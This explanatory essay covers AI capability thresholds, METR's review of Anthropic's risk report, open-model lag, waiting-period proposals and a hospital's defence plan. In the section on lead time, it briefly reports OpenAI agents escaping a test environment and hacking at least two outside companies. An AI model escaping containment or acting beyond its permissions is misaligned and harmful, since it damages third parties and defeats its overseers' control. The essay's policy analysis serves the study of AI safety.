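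Anthropic would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also consider the threshold met if the pace of progress doubled with AI's help. Anthropic would have to "observe or expect" twice both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and its fastest sustained pace without such help. Automation would also have to be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend would have to seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

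Making two years' progress in one is a higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity. In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain in all, so two years' progress would be an 81-fold gain. If compute still only tripled, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve 27-fold in that year, which is three years of normal algorithmic progress.

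In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking they had not.

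A measurement could hardly have settled whether the true figure was above 2. If the August figure was about as uncertain as METR's October estimate (1.3 to 3), a best estimate of 1.97 means there was close to an even chance that it was. Anthropic's "less than 2" accurately described the estimate but gave readers little idea how close it was to 2.

METR's wider assessment of Anthropic came out the same day. According to thezvi, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that, in her own view, the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

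Five days later Anthropic agreed, in a document for investors. In its filing of 26 October, before its stock market debut, it had stated that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. In the 2 November version, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the 10 November version, it announced that it had determined the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

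The day before that last filing, Anthropic published a document about its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. This is compatible with the filing, which is about where Anthropic expects its research to go rather than about a single model.

The safety margin requires acting on expected progress, because by the time faster progress appears in test scores, the research behind it is months old. Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened.

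But outsiders can't check the expectation. Anthropic removed its forecasts for future models from METR's public report, and did not specify in the filing which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Anthropic could fix most of this without revealing any methods by publishing a probability that its progress over the next twelve months will be at least twice the old rate.

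The threshold also has less effect than its importance suggests. Anthropic's plans at this level include ambitious security research, logging all critical AI development so that AI can search the records for threats, and systematic checks of its models' behaviour. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it had finished one planned measure on 6 October, an automated system for finding ways round its safeguards. When it announced that the threshold was met, it wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications".

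Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay was meant to meet a higher safety standard and that no security incident had prompted it.

Anthropic's duty to obtain an outside review should be clearer. It applies whenever a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed this threshold. Since Anthropic based its decision on future models, it is unclear whether any existing model counts.

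### Moving the line and marking your own work

Critics say that thresholds like this one are too vague to bind anyone. Anthropic's February 2026 wording, about compressing two years of progress into one, could have meant either faster progress or more productive researchers. Anthropic clarified it in April and revised it again in July, when it acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It defends flexible wording on the grounds that tests fixed years ahead may miss new dangers or raise needless alarms. That is a good reason to replace old tests, but a company can still publish, before each round of testing, which results would count as crossing the threshold.

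Companies have also changed their commitments as they got close to having to meet them. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time a model reached the third. Obsolete reported that when Claude Opus 4 needed third-level protection in May 2025, Anthropic had general capability thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed warning tests it had promised. Anthropic called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to its October 2024 revision.

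The July 2026 revision took effect a week before the assessment date used in Anthropic's August risk report. Under the revision, the threshold is not crossed unless the overall pace of progress is rising, even if AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be. The timing looks bad, but the change probably made little difference, since METR found that the overall pace was rising. Anthropic publishes every change and its reasons, so critics can at least see what changed. It would be a stronger safeguard if any loosening applied only after the next assessment.

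Companies also assess themselves. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make the final decision on each risk report. The officer is co-founder Sam McCandlish, according to ETV Bharat. The forum post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objects that the October 2024 revision replaced fixed tests with executives' personal judgement.

In an outside review in May 2026, METR found that the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was "very low". Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of evidence that appeared after the release of Claude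 Opus 4.6.

Anthropic chose the reviewer and what to redact, though it can reply that the public knows about these faults because it let METR look for them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, now proposes legal requirements for risk assessments and independent testing, with evaluators working inside companies. Under his plan, regulators could block training or release, so the company that benefits from passing would no longer make the final decision.

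Finally, a threshold covers only dangers that somebody listed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi finds it odd that cyberattacks are missing from Anthropic's core risks, though he understands the argument that such attacks aren't catastrophic enough on their own. In the same year, Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of serious unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Rodriguez. Anthropic deals with some risks outside this policy, so it isn't necessarily ignoring cyber misuse, but no level of hacking ability automatically triggers the policy's stronger measures.

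Companies can decide in advance when to search for dangers they haven't yet identified, since they can't set thresholds for those dangers directly. For example, each time a model's score on a general capability index rises by a fixed amount, the company could give outside specialists several weeks to search for harmful abilities that the company's tests don't cover. Compute thresholds also help, because they trigger scrutiny of any model trained with enough compute, whatever its abilities.

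## Using the time before a capability arrives

A company or government that forecasts a dangerous capability still has to build a defence against it. The *lead time* is the time between the forecast and the capability's arrival. If the defence takes longer than that to build, it will be late, even if the forecast was accurate.

Many defences are slow to put in place. Even a good test, such as Zero Energy, takes months to build, and laws usually take much longer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree.

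### The cost of being early and the cost of being late

Planners often argue that they should assume transformative AI will arrive soon, because preparing too late would do more harm than preparing too early. Sarma and colleagues describe both outcomes. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies could deploy dangerous abilities without safeguards while governments rush to write rules. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, early preparation will still have produced trained staff and good tests.

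The harms of acting early are harder to see. Compliance costs favour large companies over start-ups, badly designed rules can block defensive uses of AI, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted. Sarma and colleagues also warn that people can justify almost any amount of spending on safety by arguing that acting late does more harm than acting early.

A simple calculation turns the two costs into a target date. Suppose that each month a defence is ready too early costs E, and each month it is late costs L. The expected cost is lowest if the defence is ready on the date by which the ability has this chance of having arrived:

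E / (E + L)

Postponing a defence by a month helps if the capability hasn't arrived yet and does harm if it has. The defence should be ready on the date when the expected benefit of another month's delay equals the expected harm. If being a month late is nine times as bad as being a month early, that is the date by which the capability has a 10% chance of having arrived. The median arrival date, which forecasters argue about most, is the right target only if being late and being early are equally bad.

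If being ready a month late does 99 times as much harm as being ready a month early, the target is the date by which the capability has a 1% chance of arriving, and few forecasters can estimate that date reliably. The calculation also assumes that each extra month early or late adds the same amount of harm. But a bad law can do damage for years after everyone has realised it came too early, and the harm from a single catastrophe doesn't build up month by month.

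Sarma and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by sorting policies according to how much they depend on the date:

| When the policy makes sense | Examples |
|---|---|
| On any timeline | Technical experts in government, the ability to test AI systems, tracking of capability trends, forums for international coordination, safety research |
| If AI arrives soon | Strict safety requirements in the near term |
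| If AI arrives late | Waiting to see how jobs change before helping workers |

A government can often start the slow parts of a policy early and leave the rest until it is needed. For example, it doesn't need to pay for retraining until people lose their jobs, but passing the laws and building the programmes takes years. If it starts that work only after the job losses, workers will have no protection when they most need it.

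Even the policies in the first row can come too late. Sarma and colleagues admit that if AGI arrives within one to four years, as some heads of AI companies expect, many of these preparations won't be finished.

### From the first system to the cheap one

Defenders usually get some extra time after the first system with an ability appears. At first only its developer and perhaps some paying customers can use it, and the developer can block harmful requests. That control ends when an open-weight model with the same ability comes out, because users can remove that model's safeguards.

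The best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's capability index since January 2026. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. The lag is longer for cyber abilities, at six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. AISI's estimate was four to six months.

Four months currently corresponds to eight points on the index. By Naam's rule of thumb that every five points double the 80% time horizon, the leading closed model can handle tasks about three times as long.

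Researchers measure the lag between open and closed models in different ways. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) finds when a closed model first scored at least as well as each open model on an index from the company Artificial Analysis. In June the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, which GPT-5.4 had matched 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had already scored 60, and the 3.4-month figure doesn't show how long an open model would take to reach that score.

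*How far behind are open models?* comes closer to what defenders need. It sets a series of scores on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model reaching a score and the first open model doing so. In one example, DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 4.3 months.

The clock method can make the lag look longer than it is, because the first model to reach a score has often been a little lucky and testers usually try more closed models than open ones. It can also make the lag look too short. Clocks that are still running have no final value, so an average of the finished ones leaves out the abilities that open developers are finding hardest to copy.

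Cost matters too, since a criminal with a free model still has to pay for computing. On the simulated network Zero Energy, the cost of a run fell from $429 to $168 between the two Astra models. This shows that an ability can become much cheaper from one version to the next, but two prices on one network are not enough to project a trend.

During the lag, defenders can use the closed model to find flaws in their own software, fix them and get the fixes to users. Getting the fixes to users can be the weak step. Firefox's developers, for example, publish some security fixes before users receive the update that contains them, so anyone who reads a fix can work out the flaw and attack people who don't have the update yet. Epoch AI found in October that GLM 5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers can respond by shortening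 the gap between publishing a fix and shipping it. Users also need to install updates promptly, and a six-month warning is of little use to a hospital that updates its machines once a year.

A small change in the lag can decide whether a defence is ready in time. A defence that takes five months to build would be ready six weeks early if the lag were six and a half months, but a month late if the lag were four months. Faster progress could shorten the lag. If open developers stayed eight points behind while everyone improved twice as fast, they would catch up with a given ability in two months instead of four.

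Some defences would be late even with a long lag. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan give the example of protective equipment and other defences against engineered viruses, which may take too long to develop and distribute. They also note that a wider gap carries a danger. AI companies already use their best models internally for weeks or months before release, and if progress speeds up, one company could gain a large advantage over everyone else in areas such as hacking and persuasion.

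The lag also doesn't protect against the developer's own model. No open-weight model was involved in July when, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies.

### Proposals to gain time

After that incident, Altman said the industry might have to pace AI development so that society has time to "harden". The same month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary.

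The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter want to shorten the time it would take to start a slowdown. They aren't asking for one now, so the letter wouldn't delay any capability by itself. Governments would need agreements with each other and ways to check that companies were complying, both of which take a long time to build. thezvi argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that without this groundwork, coordination will either fail or happen by much worse means.

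Amodei's November proposal would slow the feedback loop directly by having companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

At METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, a wait of d days is worth growth of 2^(d/110) in the time horizon:

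| Length of the wait | Growth in that time |
|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's own wait) | 1.1-fold |
| 30 days | 1.2-fold |
| 60 days (Amodei's lower figure) | 1.5-fold |
| 90 days (Amodei's upper figure) | 1.8-fold |

All of these are smaller than the usual twofold error in METR's measurement of a single model. They also measure only how far the frontier normally moves in that time, and progress would continue during the wait.

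Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. A 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If each day of waiting continued to add about two days of delay, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months.

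Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off, so a 14-day wait for each would total 12 weeks.

Anthropic's wait covers only research aimed at improving the abilities of future models, so its staff can use a new model for security work from the first day. Kahn quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences. Allowing security work during the wait partly addresses that argument. But someone has to decide which research the wait covers, and some work, such as building a better debugging tool, helps with both security and improving future models.

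*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter version that is easier to check. The developer would send an auditor a *hash* of each checkpoint, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the model. For a fixed period afterwards, initially 10 days and perhaps later 90, the developer could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. An auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency.

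The company could keep training the model in the meantime. If the rule stopped training as well, developers would have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and improved methods would accumulate unused, then all take effect at once when training resumed.

Extra time helps only if people use it. Amodei said that delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks had helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This suggests the company used the time well, though the number doesn't show how many were serious.

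The US government has tried to get earlier warning of new capabilities. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the government also used export controls that month to make Anthropic withdraw two models until 1 July, and argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

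Thirty days is enough to run existing tests and to warn the makers of vulnerable software. But like any check tied to the release date, the framework leaves no time to build new tests and doesn't cover earlier use inside the company.

Public reports on how much AI is speeding up research could give warning before the resulting models exist. Sarma and colleagues consider this speedup the most relevant early sign of rapid gains. They expect companies to hold back from reporting it while competitors publish nothing, so they suggest a shared standard. A company that worries about speeding up its competitors, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment, could publish its rate of progress every quarter and keep the reasons confidential.

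### Capture, rivals and weak enforcement

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", in which established companies use regulation to protect themselves from competitors, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The Chinese newspaper Global Times had already described Amodei's September essay as an attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

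Sarma and colleagues' point about compliance costs partly supports this criticism, but it applies better to audits and risk assessments, which a small company would struggle to pay for, than to the waiting period. The waiting period would cover only models that advance the frontier, so the burden would fall on the leading companies, including Amodei's.

The fear of falling behind is harder to answer. If rivals didn't wait, the 126-day delay in Gould and Bostock's model would use up a lead of about four months. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants tighter controls on chip exports to China to protect the American lead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the lead is bigger than Amodei suggests. Four months is the lag for released open-weight models, and nobody outside the companies can measure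 the gap between unreleased models.

Others think the plan is too weak. thezvi doubts that the audits would have real consequences, because a company could write a risk report that met the rules without revealing much. He also says the evaluators companies have let in don't get the full "employee-like access" they were promised. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

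### Preparing without a date

Some people would rather make society resilient than try to predict when an AI capability will arrive. Hospitals can keep offline backups, software companies can deliver updates faster, and laboratories can improve their security. These measures also protect against human attackers, so they are worth having even if every AI forecast is wrong.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) because they expect AI to spread slowly. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and when it does half of them. The essay gives a 25% chance that this gap will be less than three years and a 50% chance that it will be less than ten. By comparison, it estimates that personal computers came into use in most jobs about 20 years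 after they would have been invaluable there.

Other people favour resilience because they don't trust the forecasts. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work and the many forecasts of AI progress that have turned out too slow give them good reason. thezvi is more willing to forecast, but in *Quickly, There’s No Time* he accepts only plans that would work whether or not superintelligence arrived in 2027.

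In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) expects that a mature understanding of AI risks could take decades to develop. He therefore argues that companies should adopt rough protections early and keep revising them, as they do with their products. A company can do this without knowing exactly when a capability will arrive, as long as it revises its protections faster than the danger grows.

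The argument that AI will spread slowly is much stronger for jobs than for attacks. Millions of employers have to change how they work before AI transforms the labour market, but one criminal group can use a new ability the week it appears. Defences also work only against particular dangers. Offline backups, for example, do nothing against a biological virus. A government that can't afford every defence therefore has to guess which dangers will come first, and that guess is a forecast even if it includes no dates. Dates matter most for the defences that take longest to build, because people have to start work on them long before there is any sign of an attack.

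### An agenda for one meeting

A group can combine all this in an afternoon safety meeting. Suppose a hospital group meets on 7 December 2026, six days after AISI published the Zero Energy result. The group can't slow AI down, so it has to plan its own defences. The probabilities, costs and building times in this example are invented.

The group first defines the capability in a statement that someone could check: an open-weight model, without human help, solves Zero Energy in at least half of its runs for no more than $500 a run. No security team defended the Zero Energy network, so the group should worry most about its hospitals that have nobody on watch at night.

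OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which solved the range for $429 a run, in early September. With a lag of four months, an equivalent open-weight model would arrive in early January 2027. With a lag of six to seven months, it would arrive in March or early April. These lags are averages, so the group allows for a longer one. It estimates a 10% chance that the open-weight model arrives by the end of January, 50% by the end of April and 90% by the end of 2027.

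**Preparation time.** The group thinks a late month would cost nine times as much as an early one, so its target is the 10% date, 31 January. It then works out when each defence would be ready if work started immediately, and reads the chance of being too late off straight lines between its three dates:

| Defence | Time to build | Ready | Chance the ability arrives first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security staff on duty at night | 2 months | Early February | 13% |
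| Tested offline backups | 3 months | Early March | 26% |
| Updates installed within two days | 4 months | Early April | 40% |
| Separate network for medical devices | 8 months | Early August | 66% |

None of them meets the target. If the group had met in early September, when GPT-6 Astra came out, the first three would have been ready by the end of January. The group can still reduce the risk from the slowest project by moving the intensive care machines to the new network first.

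The group starts all four projects now, because they would be useful against ordinary criminals too. It holds off on cutting the remote access that suppliers use to repair equipment, because that would delay repairs. It will cut that access if an outside tester reports that an open-weight model has solved either of AISI's earlier, weakly defended ranges in at least half of its runs.

The head of IT security is responsible for watching for that report and can cut off the access without calling another meeting. Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic triggers, partly because AI has repeatedly passed remarkable milestones without any dramatic change in policy. The group therefore lets its head of IT security decide not to act, provided they send the chief executive a written reason within two days.
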